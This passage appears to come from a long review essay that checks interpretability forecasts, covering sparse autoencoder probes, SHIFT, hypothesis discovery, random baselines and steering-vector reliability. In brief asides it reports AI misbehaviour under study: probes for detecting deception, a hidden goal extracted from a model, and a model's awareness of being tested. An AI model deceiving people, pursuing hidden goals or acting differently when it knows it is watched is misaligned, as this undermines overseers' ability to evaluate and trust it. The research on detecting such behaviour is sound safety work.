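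The earlier post forecast that sparse probes would become more powerful as larger autoencoders became available. In the paper, dictionary size made little difference between about 16,000 and one million latents. Newer designs did slightly better than older ones, but the difference could have been due to chance. These results are evidence against the forecast, but the earlier post already included autoencoders with a million latents, so the check is inconclusive until someone tests larger ones.

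### Marks's objections

Marks's main objection to the DeepMind test was that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not have beaten a dense probe. Suppose harmful requests come in 50 equally common kinds, such as poisoning and forgery, and a perfect autoencoder has one latent for each kind. A sparse probe limited to 20 latents detects 40% of the harmful requests and gives the other 60% the same scores as harmless ones, so its AUROC is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. A dense probe that has learned all 50 directions scores 1.0.

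A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* made the same objection to Kantamneni and colleagues' test, and added that the model might represent some concepts more clearly at layers other than the one tested. Someone defending the paper conceded in reply that using one layer for every task somewhat favoured the baselines, but said it would be surprising if testing more layers made a big difference. This forecast is loose and remains unchecked.

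Smith and colleagues had also admitted in their original post that they were no longer sure a perfect autoencoder should win. Still, the example of the 50 kinds doesn't fit their data very well, because it also predicts a low score on familiar requests, where the sparse probes were nearly perfect.

Kantamneni and colleagues pointed to a way to test Marks's objection. In simple models, such as those trained on board games, researchers may know which concepts the model uses. They could build a sparse probe from the true directions and compare it with a dense probe on changed data. A clear win for the sparse probe would count against the objection, and a loss would support it. Marks didn't propose such an experiment or predict its result, so the verdict on this part of the reply is "reinterpretation only".

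Marks also argued that the result showed a limitation of interpretability in general, not of sparse autoencoders in particular. Marks thought the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few understandable concepts. Marks doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability when people use it only to classify and never examine its direction. On this view, the sparse autoencoder had lost to an ordinary machine-learning method, which should make us less optimistic about the whole field. This is also a reinterpretation, but an unusual one for a proponent, because it makes the bad news apply more widely.

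This objection doesn't account for the results from the autoencoders' copies. A perfect autoencoder would reproduce every activation exactly, and a dense probe would do just as well on the copy as on the original, so the loss of 0.048 comes from flaws in these particular autoencoders. Marks accepted that poor reconstruction should lower people's opinion of sparse autoencoders specifically, and later explained that the objection applied only to experiments that restrict a probe to a few latents.

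Marks suggested that a fairer test would let people read the latents' labels and decide which ones the probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something similar with an AI model as the judge. For three datasets on which sparse probes had done badly out of distribution, they asked OpenAI's o1 to rank eight latents by relevance and put the ones that looked spurious last. On two of the datasets, a probe using only the top latent beat a probe using all eight out of distribution, by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar data. This is some evidence against the idea that bad latents were the main problem, but three datasets are too few to be sure, and a human judge might choose better. Marks gave no task or expected score for the fairer test, so there is no forecast to check.

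### Nanda's answer and the model's own concepts

Nanda replied that the harmful-request test was only one reason the team changed direction. Other attempts to use sparse autoencoders, such as to make models forget dangerous knowledge, had also failed. The autoencoders missed some concepts and split or merged others in odd ways. Most of their successes against proper baselines seemed niche or contrived. Nanda would have been content with a sparse probe that came close to the dense one, but thought a clear gap meant the autoencoder hadn't found the right concepts.

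Several failures are stronger evidence if they are independent. Suppose we start out 50% confident that sparse autoencoders are a major advance, and each of three failures is twice as likely if they aren't. If the failures are independent, they multiply the odds against a major advance by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which makes us 89% confident that sparse autoencoders aren't one. If all three have the same cause, such as one flawed set of autoencoders, they count as a single failure and we should be only 67% confident.

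The negative results were partly independent of each other. Kantamneni and colleagues used DeepMind's Gemma Scope autoencoders, as did Smith and colleagues, and Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both projects. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using another group's autoencoders. Smith and colleagues also cited work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting deception.

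Others objected that the test started from a human concept. A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues pointed out that a linear probe is almost the ideal tool for finding a concept that people have already defined and labelled. The model might use a slightly different concept, which the commenter called "schmarmful" intent. An autoencoder could capture that concept and still score worse than a probe on human labels. The commenter thought it would be more damning if sparse autoencoders failed to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it would refuse a request after reading part of it.

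That experiment would separate the two explanations better than another test on human labels. The commenter didn't predict which method would do better, though, so this reply is also a reinterpretation. It also raises a practical problem, because people who want to block harmful requests need a detector for their own concept of harm, and a tool that finds only the model's concept may not help them.

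Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, replied that unsupervised learning was valuable because it could reveal something new. This is an early form of the argument that sparse autoencoders are for discovery.

### What Marks believed beforehand, and SHIFT

A scope restriction is less suspicious if its author held the same view before the method failed. In the comments on the DeepMind post, Marks listed three earlier statements to show that the view predated the failure. One described a planned method that would need only a "vague understanding" of a model. Another was a private message to Nanda about looking for applications that needed little insight into how a model works. In the third, from April 2024, Marks said that even a poor understanding of models might already be enough for some safety applications. Nanda was part of the same discussion and could have disputed the account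 of the message.

These statements show that Marks didn't lower the standard for success after March 2025. They don't predict the result of any experiment, so they don't make the reply a successful forecast. Marks also conceded that many other people had hoped for a complete and accurate account of everything in a model, and that those people should change their minds.

Marks thinks interpretability is most useful when people can't collect data that separate the behaviour they want from the behaviour they don't. For example, it may be hard to find cases that distinguish a model that says what it believes from one that says what its user believes. Another commenter doubted that people would often be unable to collect such data if they put as much effort into it as into interpretability.

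The planned method became SHIFT. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes and criticises it. Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on a classifier that had to tell nurses from professors by their biographies. In the training data, gender matched profession perfectly. The classifier relied heavily on gender and was right only 63% of the time on data where gender and profession were unrelated. A classifier trained on such balanced data scored 93%.

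SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders to find the latents that most affect the classifier's answers. A person then inspects these latents and zeroes the ones irrelevant to the task, here those about gender. With some further training, this brought accuracy back to 93% without balanced training data. A dense probe can't do this by itself, because nothing in its training data distinguishes gender from profession.

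But a much simpler method got the same result. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, then training an ordinary probe on layer 1 of the model, gave 93.7%. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, deletion gave 86.5%, compared with 88.5% for SHIFT before further training. So the simple method's advantage depends on the layer, but it comes close to SHIFT either way.

SHIFT may have worked for much the same reason. Of the 55 latents that Marks and colleagues had set to zero, 10 came from the very start of the model, where activations represent individual tokens. Setting only those 10 to zero gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 84% for setting only the other 45 to zero. With the other 45, accuracy for the group on which the classifier did worst was also much lower, at 58.5% instead of 72.3%.

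Marks accepted that this weakened the case for SHIFT working on harder problems, but still thought it could help where almost nothing else would. Deleting words won't help when the unwanted pattern isn't tied to particular words, and neither will SHIFT if it succeeded only because it did the equivalent of deleting words. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* suggests that a better test would be to use SHIFT to improve a probe that detects deception. Marks made no forecast about such a test.

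### The DeepMind team's forecasts and later course

Smith and colleagues also forecast that sparse autoencoders and related methods were unlikely to be a game-changer "any time soon", and might never be one. They gave no date and didn't say what would count as a game-changer. Marks wasn't expecting one either, so the forecast, if it came true, could count only against people with more ambitious hopes.

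The Google DeepMind team returned to the question in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). It had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer models and now preferred to measure progress on practical tasks. Nanda had described a similar change of mind to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July. The team wrote that its prediction about sparse probes "by and large seems to have been false", and regretted spending much of 2024 improving reconstruction and sparsity without testing whether this made the autoencoders more useful.

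It also described how, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used steering to make the model less aware that it was being tested. The best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The DeepMind team said it would "certainly have predicted" in 2024 that sparse autoencoders would make this easier. These results all favor its March forecast, but the check is inconclusive because the team did not define "game-changer."

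In March the team had also predicted that sparse autoencoders would remain useful in some situations, and was most hopeful about using them to explore mysterious behaviour in models. The general prediction is too vague to be proved wrong. The successes that Google DeepMind listed in December are weak evidence for the more specific hope. The team already knew about one of them in March, the extraction of a hidden goal from a model. Another, the discovery that a model plans ahead, came out around the time of the exchange with Marks and used a related method called a cross-layer transcoder. A proper check needs later discoveries and a comparison with simpler ways of making them.

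One later result favoured sparse autoencoders as classifiers. It came from work by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the Japanese firm Rakuten on detecting personal information in text. Goodfire argued that earlier tests had mostly used clean labels and test data much like the training data. This describes the two main studies poorly, since Smith and colleagues tested new jailbreaks and Kantamneni and colleagues tested both flipped labels and changed data. The DeepMind team called the result an interesting counterpoint but noted that the sparse autoencoder still lost when all the data were in English. This reply is closest to a repair, because Goodfire changed the task and reported the scores without an earlier public forecast.

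Another of the March forecasts has done better. Smith and colleagues expected that linear probes could monitor the most advanced models for unsafe behaviour using little compute. Kramár and colleagues reported in 2026 that Google now uses probes in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The forecast has held up, although the same company made and checked it, and Kramár was on both teams. This result does little to settle the dispute, because Marks hadn't denied that probes make good classifiers.

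The team kept making sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, also from December 2025, introduced a new set for Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. The team said it was still giving basic research on sparse autoencoders a low priority but hoped others would find them useful. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that they were responding to a surge of work that used sparse autoencoders to study how models produce complex behaviour.

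Some of the changes came from the work reported in March. The team fine-tuned the new autoencoders for chat models on conversations, a step that had closed about half the gap in the harmful-request test. It also discouraged latents from being active on too many tokens, and used a training method called Matryoshka that reduces the tendency of specific latents to activate in place of a general one. The *sae probes* package makes it easier to run the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues on other models. Anyone who thinks these changes fix the problem could predict the new autoencoders' scores before running the tests.

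## The reply that sparse autoencoders are for discovery

McGrath had remarked that unsupervised learning can reveal something new. In June 2025, five researchers at Cornell and Berkeley developed this idea into a full argument in a preprint on the negative results. In *Position*, the version published at the machine learning conference ICML, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that sparse autoencoders are "powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts", even if other methods are better at acting on known ones. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher doesn't know in advance which concept answers the question. Everyone understands surprise, for example, but a researcher may not know that surprise predicts which headlines people click on.

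### How the argument divides earlier results

In the tests that sparse autoencoders failed, researchers chose the concept beforehand. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether detectors could tell if a name belonged to a basketball player, and Wu and colleagues, whose tests a later section covers, tried to make a model talk about a given subject. Peng and colleagues suggest that simpler detectors won because they read the original activation, which contains more information than the autoencoder's copy, and that prompting beat steering because developers train models to follow prompts.

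Peng and colleagues place two lines of work on the positive side. One is hypothesis generation, using a method that the same five researchers had published earlier in 2025. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the method in three steps. A sparse autoencoder turns each text into a list of latent values. A statistical model picks the few latents that best predict an outcome, such as clicks. A language model then describes how texts in which a latent is strongly active differ from texts in which it is inactive. Peng and colleagues report that this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and that raters found them more helpful.

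The other line of work is Anthropic's study of how a language model plans ahead. After the model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before it began the next line. The study found this without anyone having to guess "rabbit" in advance, and further experiments confirmed that the model was planning the rhyme.

Peng and colleagues also explain why a faulty latent does less harm in discovery than in detection. Once a latent has suggested a hypothesis, researchers can label the texts for that concept directly and check whether it predicts the outcome. They can then catch a false lead, whereas the same fault in a detector lowers its score. This is a good argument about false leads, but the information an autoencoder loses is still a problem for discovery, because researchers won't know to look for concepts missing from the dictionary.

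At least one earlier result doesn't fit the division. Latents had exposed faults in some of the datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues used, which looks like discovering an unknown, but logistic regression exposed the same faults.

### Scope restriction or forecast?

Peng and colleagues built their argument on results they already knew, including their own, so those results can't test it. Saying that sparse autoencoders are for discovery is, by itself, a scope restriction. But Peng and colleagues also claim that the baselines that win on known concepts are "less equipped" to list unknown concepts that satisfy some objective. This claim applies to experiments that nobody had run in June 2025. It would be wrong if researchers could get equally good hypotheses by asking a language model how two sets of texts differ, or by clustering the texts and describing the clusters. The forecast has a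 clear direction, but it is loose because Peng and colleagues didn't name a dataset, a measure or a margin.

The paper's title has since become harder to refute. In June 2025 it was *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The ICML title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, drops the second half. The original implied that sparse autoencoders would keep losing at tasks with known concepts, so a later win on such a task would have been evidence against it. In the ICML text, Peng and colleagues write that these wins are becoming more common, and they don't rule out others. A 2026 rebuttal in the steering dispute makes the distinction between the two uses even less clear. The ICML abstract still presents that distinction as what separates the negative results from the positive ones. But if wins on known concepts don't count against the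 argument, only comparisons on unknown concepts can test it.

### Comparisons with language models

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) notes that social scientists have begun to use sparse autoencoders to generate hypotheses. Such use doesn't show that they work better than simpler tools. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, December 2025) compares them more directly. Its co-authors include Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, who had worked on the harmful-request test.

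Jiang and colleagues looked for differences between two models' answers. They fed the answers to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which of its autoencoder's latents were active. For each latent, they calculated the difference between the percentages of the two models' answers in which it was active. A language model relabelled the 200 latents with the largest differences and condensed them into at most ten hypotheses. For the baselines, a language model listed the differences between the two models' answers to each prompt. The researchers then either had it summarise the list or sorted the differences into ten clusters. Another language model judged how often each hypothesis was true of the answers.

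On average, the autoencoder's hypotheses described larger differences. When there were many models to compare, the autoencoder could reuse the activations, so it needed 3.5 million tokens, compared with 25.3 million and 27.5 million for the baselines. With only two sets of answers to compare, it needed about half as many tokens as the baselines.

With either method, the biggest finding about xAI's Grok-4 was that it offered further help more often than any of the other models. The difference was 46.3 points for the autoencoder's hypothesis and 46.1 for the clustering baseline's. Each method also found things that the other missed. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, only the autoencoder detected corrupted characters, a difference of 35 points, and only the baselines detected its habit of adding "TL;DR" summaries, a difference of about 17 points.

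Jiang and colleagues also tried the simplest baseline, showing GPT-5 two sets of texts and asking for the main difference. They used texts whose main difference they already knew, and a judge gave 1 point for a correct description, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one.

| Known difference | Sparse autoencoder | Asking GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Film genre | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Tone of an answer | 0.80 | 0.78 |

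GPT-5 was clearly better on films and about equal on tone. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the judge considered five latents from the autoencoder but only one sentence from GPT-5. Still, a result like this would count against the forecast.

The autoencoder did better at finding unexpected combinations. Jiang and colleagues hid a few odd texts, such as Croatian ones full of emojis, in a collection of 1,000. The autoencoder recovered the combinations, while a language model found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. In the data used to train a model called Tulu-3, the autoencoder linked maths prompts with "hope" in the answers, a link the language-model baseline missed. This led the researchers to the phrase "I hope it is correct", which Tulu-3 had learned to add to some of its answers. The Tulu-3 finding is the best evidence for Peng and colleagues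 in these comparisons, because the researchers had not specified what to look for and then confirmed the finding by testing Tulu-3 on new prompts.

Two months later, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), again including Nanda, repeated the comparison of models with a better language-model baseline in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They also improved the autoencoder method by including the prompt as well as the answer in its input, since the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was "Should I help my friend?" or "Should I hurt my friend?"

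They changed the scoring too. Jiang and colleagues had used the difference in how often a hypothesis was true of each set of answers. Kempf and colleagues show that a score of this kind mixes up two things, the frequency *f* with which the hypothesis applies at all and its accuracy *a* in picking the right model when it does:

combined score = *f* × (2*a* − 1)

A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1 × (2 × 1 − 1) = 0.1. One that applies to every prompt but is right only 55% of the time gets the same score, 1 × (2 × 0.55 − 1) = 0.1. The score doesn't distinguish a rare but reliable difference from a hypothesis that is little better than chance, so Kempf and colleagues reported frequency and accuracy separately, on 500 prompts that neither method had seen. They also had three language models rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was.

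They compared three pairs of models:

- **A Qwen model before and after training on risky financial advice.** Both methods found the harmful advice. Only the language-model method noticed that the retrained model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The autoencoder picked up patterns specific to finance, such as recommending aggressive growth strategies.
- **A Gemma model before and after training to assume that the user is a woman.** Neither method found the assumption. The researchers later established that the model had never expressed it in its answers to these prompts.
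- **Two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.** Both methods found that the newer version used more tables, and a manual check confirmed a rise from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers. The language-model method described tables that organise information, while the autoencoder described the characters used to draw them.

The two methods were about equal in accuracy, frequency and interest. The language model's hypotheses were more abstract, and a larger share of them passed a check against the data they came from. The test's main weakness is that it can't count differences that both methods missed. Auditing games, in which one team hides a property for others to find, address part of this problem. Even so, the result is close to the one that would count against Peng and colleagues, since a fairly simple baseline produced hypotheses that were about as good. The ICML version of their paper cites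 Jiang and colleagues as a success for sparse autoencoders but doesn't mention this comparison.

A newer system has also outperformed the hypothesis-generation method that Peng and colleagues developed. Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, built the system, ExperiGen, from two language-model agents. One proposes a hypothesis, the other tests it statistically, and the first revises it based on the result. On ten tasks, ExperiGen's hypotheses predicted outcomes better than those of earlier methods, including the autoencoder method, by 7 to 17 percentage points on average. Data scientists who reviewed its findings judged fewer than 5% of them to be false, compared with 20 to 25% for the earlier methods.

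One of the false findings was that members of the US Congress who say "I ask unanimous consent" tend to be Republicans. The phrase is associated with whichever party holds the majority, so the pattern reverses in other sessions. The autoencoder method could probably avoid this mistake, because its second step can take account of other known factors, as *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* explains. ExperiGen's win also doesn't contradict a forecast about simple baselines, because ExperiGen is far more elaborate than clustering or a single question to GPT-5.

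### Random baselines

Discovery also depends on whether the dictionary contains the concepts to be discovered. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, most designs recovered little beyond the most common directions when some directions were much more common than others. BatchTopK recovered about 9% of the total. They counted a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity to some latent was above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Missing the rarer directions is a bad sign for discovery, because people are more likely to know about common patterns already. But the TopK design did much better, so 9% is not a limit on sparse autoencoders in general. Real activations may also be easier or harder than artificial ones.

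Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model. There, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with ones in which they had made either the encoder or the decoder random and trained only the rest. These are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders on one layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Autoencoder | Random part | Variance explained | Probing accuracy with one latent | Editing score |
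|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | None | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | Latents' directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Latents' directions, which can move slightly | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | What each latent responds to, apart from its threshold | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as what language Parisians speak.

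The abstract's claim that the random baselines "match" trained autoencoders is too strong. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, trained autoencoders did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, although many of the gaps were small. The abstract gives baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, but these come from different baselines, and the one that scored 0.69 in probing scored only 0.55 in editing.

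The soft-frozen decoder is the most troubling case. Each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. With *m* latents and *n* entries per activation, the chance that at least one latent can reach a given concept's direction is at most

*m* × exp(−*n* × 0.8² ÷ 2)

For 73,728 latents and 2,304 entries, this is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. Yet this autoencoder did as well at editing as the fully trained one. A good editing score is therefore very weak evidence that the latents' directions match the model's concepts.

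The encoder matters more for hypothesis generation, because a latent's label describes when the latent is active, and the encoder determines that. Korznikov and colleagues found that the labels got much worse when they froze the encoder than when they froze only the decoder, which still let the encoder learn to detect real patterns in text. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of the latents had labels that scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5 and the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. The random baselines are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that sparse autoencoders reveal the concepts a model uses than against the claim that they find useful patterns in text. Peng and colleagues make both claims. Running their hypothesis-generation method with a frozen encoder would test the second claim directly.

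Korznikov and colleagues addressed the objection that latents might be meaningful only in groups. When they probed with five latents instead of one, trained autoencoders beat the best random ones by 3.0% to 7.9%, which they considered too little to support the objection. In a later version of the paper, they describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They add that a new design that substantially outperforms the random baselines would be stronger evidence of real learning.

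### Verdict by the six steps

The reply's verdict is "check inconclusive" because tests of its forecast that simple baselines are worse at discovery gave mixed results. The autoencoder found larger differences in the first comparison of models and a link in Tulu-3's training data that the baseline had missed. But GPT-5 beat it on film genres, and a better language-model baseline matched it in the second comparison of models. If Peng and colleagues had forecast that autoencoders would clearly outperform language models at comparing models, the forecast would have failed.

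## Steering vectors that fail on many inputs

Researchers compute a steering vector directly from contrast pairs, without a dictionary of latents, so a badly trained autoencoder can't explain its failures. A single vector often shifts the model's behavior as intended on some inputs and in the opposite direction on others. Since 2024 researchers have looked for ways to predict when this will happen.

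### Measuring the effect on one input

With contrast pairs, the steering vector *s* is the average difference in activations between the two answers to each of *N* questions:

*s* = (1/*N*) × Σ [*a*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *a*(*x*, *y*⁻)]

Here *y*⁺ is the answer to question *x* that shows the behaviour, *y*⁻ is the other answer, and *a* is the activation at the answer token. If the behaviour is honesty and the question is whether the sky is often blue, *y*⁺ is "Yes" and *y*⁻ is "No".

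Researchers then steer the model on new questions and read the logits, the raw scores that the model gives to each possible next token. The effect on one question is the change in the gap between the two answers:

*m* = logit(*y*⁺) − logit(*y*⁻)

effect = *m* with steering − *m* without steering

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a logit of 3 and "No" a logit of 1 on the question about the sky, so *m* is 2. With steering, the logits become 4 and 0, so *m* is 4 and the effect is +2. A negative effect means steering made the desired answer less likely.

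Suppose the honest answer is "Yes" to five of ten questions and "No" to the other five. Steering has an effect of +2 on each "Yes" question and −0.5 on each "No" question, so the average effect is (5 × 2 − 5 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = +0.75. Steering seems to work on average, although it makes the model less honest on half the questions.

### How often steering goes the wrong way

Tan and colleagues found datasets much like this one. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, and measured each steering effect as the slope of a line fitted across seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They balanced the data so that "Yes" and "No", or "A" and "B", were each the desired answer equally often. The models were still often easier to steer towards one label, and which label this was varied between datasets.

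Datasets that steered well on one model tended to steer well on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order. Datasets that steered well with ordinary prompts also tended to do so with altered ones, with correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. If so, some property of a dataset might predict how well it steers.

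Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for such a property in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They used one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and 36 datasets of the same kind, training each vector on 250 examples and testing it on 500 others. About a third of the inputs moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun (2026) covers the same experiments in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Even in the six datasets that steered best, between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the type of training prompt.

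Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested far more models but different methods. Two of the methods, function vectors and task vectors, compress worked examples of a task into a vector. Adding or inserting this vector should let the model do the task without seeing the examples. The tests of these two methods covered 11 tasks, such as translating words, and up to 36 models from 14 families. With default settings, function vectors reached 90% of the accuracy of prompting with five worked examples in only 20% of the model-task combinations. A search for better settings raised this to 52%. Task vectors reached the same threshold in 35%.

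The third method, DoLa, compares the predictions of early and late layers. It clearly helped a model from the Llama 1 family, on which its inventors had reported results, but did little for most other models. Da Silva and colleagues suspected that a late phase of training in newer models was responsible, but they found no significant difference between versions of one model, OLMo, from before and after this phase. Their study shows that other kinds of steering are unreliable too, but it doesn't measure how many inputs moved the wrong way, so it can't confirm the figure of one third.

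### Noisy data and badly chosen behaviours

Tan and colleagues suggested that steering might have failed on some inputs because some datasets were too small or of low quality. They also suggested that the model might not represent some behaviours as a single direction, or might represent one behaviour as several. They left these explanations for others to test and named no result that would rule out the data explanation, so that explanation is a reinterpretation.

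Later experiments count against the idea that better training prompts would fix the failures. Braun and colleagues tried seven types of training prompt, some with instructions or worked examples that encouraged the behaviour. No type was clearly best, and the share of inputs steered in the wrong direction stayed between 29% and 43%. More data wouldn't have helped much either, because most vectors trained on 150 examples already pointed in nearly the same direction as those trained on 500. All the test prompts had the same plain format, though, which may have put vectors from the more elaborate training prompts at a disadvantage.

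Attributing steering failures to the choice of behaviour is more useful if someone predicts which behaviours will work. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100. The average score was 90.8 for personality traits and 51.4 for imitations of public figures. They concluded that steering can bring out a model's dispositions but is poor at supplying knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life.

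The evidence on formatting is mixed. Bas and Novak found that formatting cues and stock characters, such as pirates, reached the highest peak scores. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* found on three small models that steering towards formatting, such as emojis or capital letters, succeeded only about half as often as steering towards personas and topics. Its researchers wrote their own list of 150 concepts because they considered an earlier benchmark's list too specific. Even so, difference-of-means vectors produced a coherent answer with the desired concept only 16 to 22% of the time. Those averages include many steering strengths that were too low or too high, so a user who tuned the strength would do better.

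### Agreement between training examples

Braun and colleagues proposed a condition that researchers can measure before they steer anything. A steering vector is an average of many differences, and these may point in similar or conflicting directions. Two invented datasets, each with two differences of the same length, show why this matters:

| Differences | Steering vector | Cosine similarity to the vector | Length of each difference ÷ length of the vector |
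|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 0.32 | 3.16 |

In the second dataset, most of each difference cancels out, and the remaining vector resembles neither example. Directional agreement is the average of the cosine similarities. Among the 36 datasets, those with higher agreement tended to have larger effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. In the thesis, the ratio corresponding to the last column averaged about 2 for the most steerable datasets and more than 4 for the least steerable.

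A second condition is how well the two kinds of answer separate along the steering direction:

*d*′ = distance between the two averages ÷ typical spread within each group

If the two groups' averages are 1 and −1 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, *d*′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, *d*′ is 1 and many activations are closer to the other group's average. Steering was also more reliable on datasets with a higher *d*′.

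One result from the thesis weakens the case that agreement causes better steering. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better. Braun accepts that agreement and steerability may both result from the model representing the behaviour as one coherent direction. Researchers could still use agreement to compare behaviours, as long as they measure it with the same type of prompt.

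Braun and colleagues expected their results to carry over to some other methods that add a constant vector, including function vectors. The thesis makes the same forecast for other language models, based partly on preliminary results. Neither forecast includes numbers. The verdict for other methods is "forecast unchecked".

Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation between steering success and the separation between positive and negative examples (*r* = −0.045). They measured the size of the difference, but not whether individual differences agreed or how much the two groups overlapped. In the table above, for example, all the differences are equally long, but only one pair agrees. The result therefore counts against choosing behaviours by the size of the difference. It provides very little evidence about directional agreement, although it looks like a failed check for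 other models.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, came closer to a proper check. They argue that a good vector often exists, but that finding the right layer and strength takes many attempts. They tested this with 20 new concepts on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, using free-form answers instead of multiple choice. Layers where the differences agreed more were much more likely to steer well. When they searched only the 15 layers with the highest agreement, getting within 5% of the best score took an average of 8.2 attempts instead of 13.7. The average final score hardly changed, but the restriction noticeably lowered scores for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points out of 100.

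This shortcut counts as "repair on known data" because Robertson and colleagues used the same 20 concepts to find the pattern and to test the search. Their argument also doesn't explain the earlier failures very well, because Tan and colleagues had also searched every layer and found that nearly the same layer was best for many datasets.

Robertson and colleagues also tried to predict which concepts would steer badly. They divided the agreement between differences from the same question by the overall agreement, and called the ratio granularity. A high ratio means the concept's direction changes from one question to the next. Concepts with higher granularity had lower best scores, but the correlation of −0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Braun would expect this result on newer models. But the scores don't show how many inputs moved the wrong way, so the check on reliability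 is inconclusive.

### Can the model already say the word?

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes another condition, that a steering vector works only if the model's final output step can turn its direction into the intended word. Billa tested this with the logit lens, which applies that output step to earlier layers. He measured how often the correct token came first at each layer and took the highest value as the concept's score.

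The scores predicted the strongest steering effect on 24 sets of two-answer questions, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 on five models. For example, naming continents had a peak accuracy of 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target word by 0.77 on Llama 3.1 8B. In another test on Gemma 2 2B, steering at a late layer that the method recommended made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect.

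Billa also found that a trained probe could classify a concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, although steering at the early layers did nothing. Good separation is therefore not enough for steering to work. This is consistent with the findings about *d*′, because Braun and colleagues compared behaviours at one layer, while Billa compared layers.

The high correlations partly reflect easy cases. Steering hardly works for concepts that the logit lens never detects, and without the lowest-scoring concepts the correlation fell to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models, though it stayed above 0.8 on larger ones. The 24 sets also had matching formats, and among sets that differed in format and number of answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and could easily have been chance. All the answers were single tokens, whereas most people who steer a model want to change whole responses.

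Billa forecasts that steering a new concept will have almost no effect if its peak accuracy is below 0.05, and will probably be useful if it is above 0.1. Two of Billa's own concepts contradict the second part. Odd and even numbers scored 0.27 and gender scored 0.50, but steering raised the probability of the target word by only 0.003 and 0.012. For gender, the model already gave the word a probability of about 0.4. The verdict for concepts outside Billa's experiments is "forecast unchecked". *Look Before You Steer* (2026) offers some evidence that geometry helps predict steering by autoencoder latents, as it found modest correlations with how crowded a latent's direction is.

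### Individual inputs and new settings

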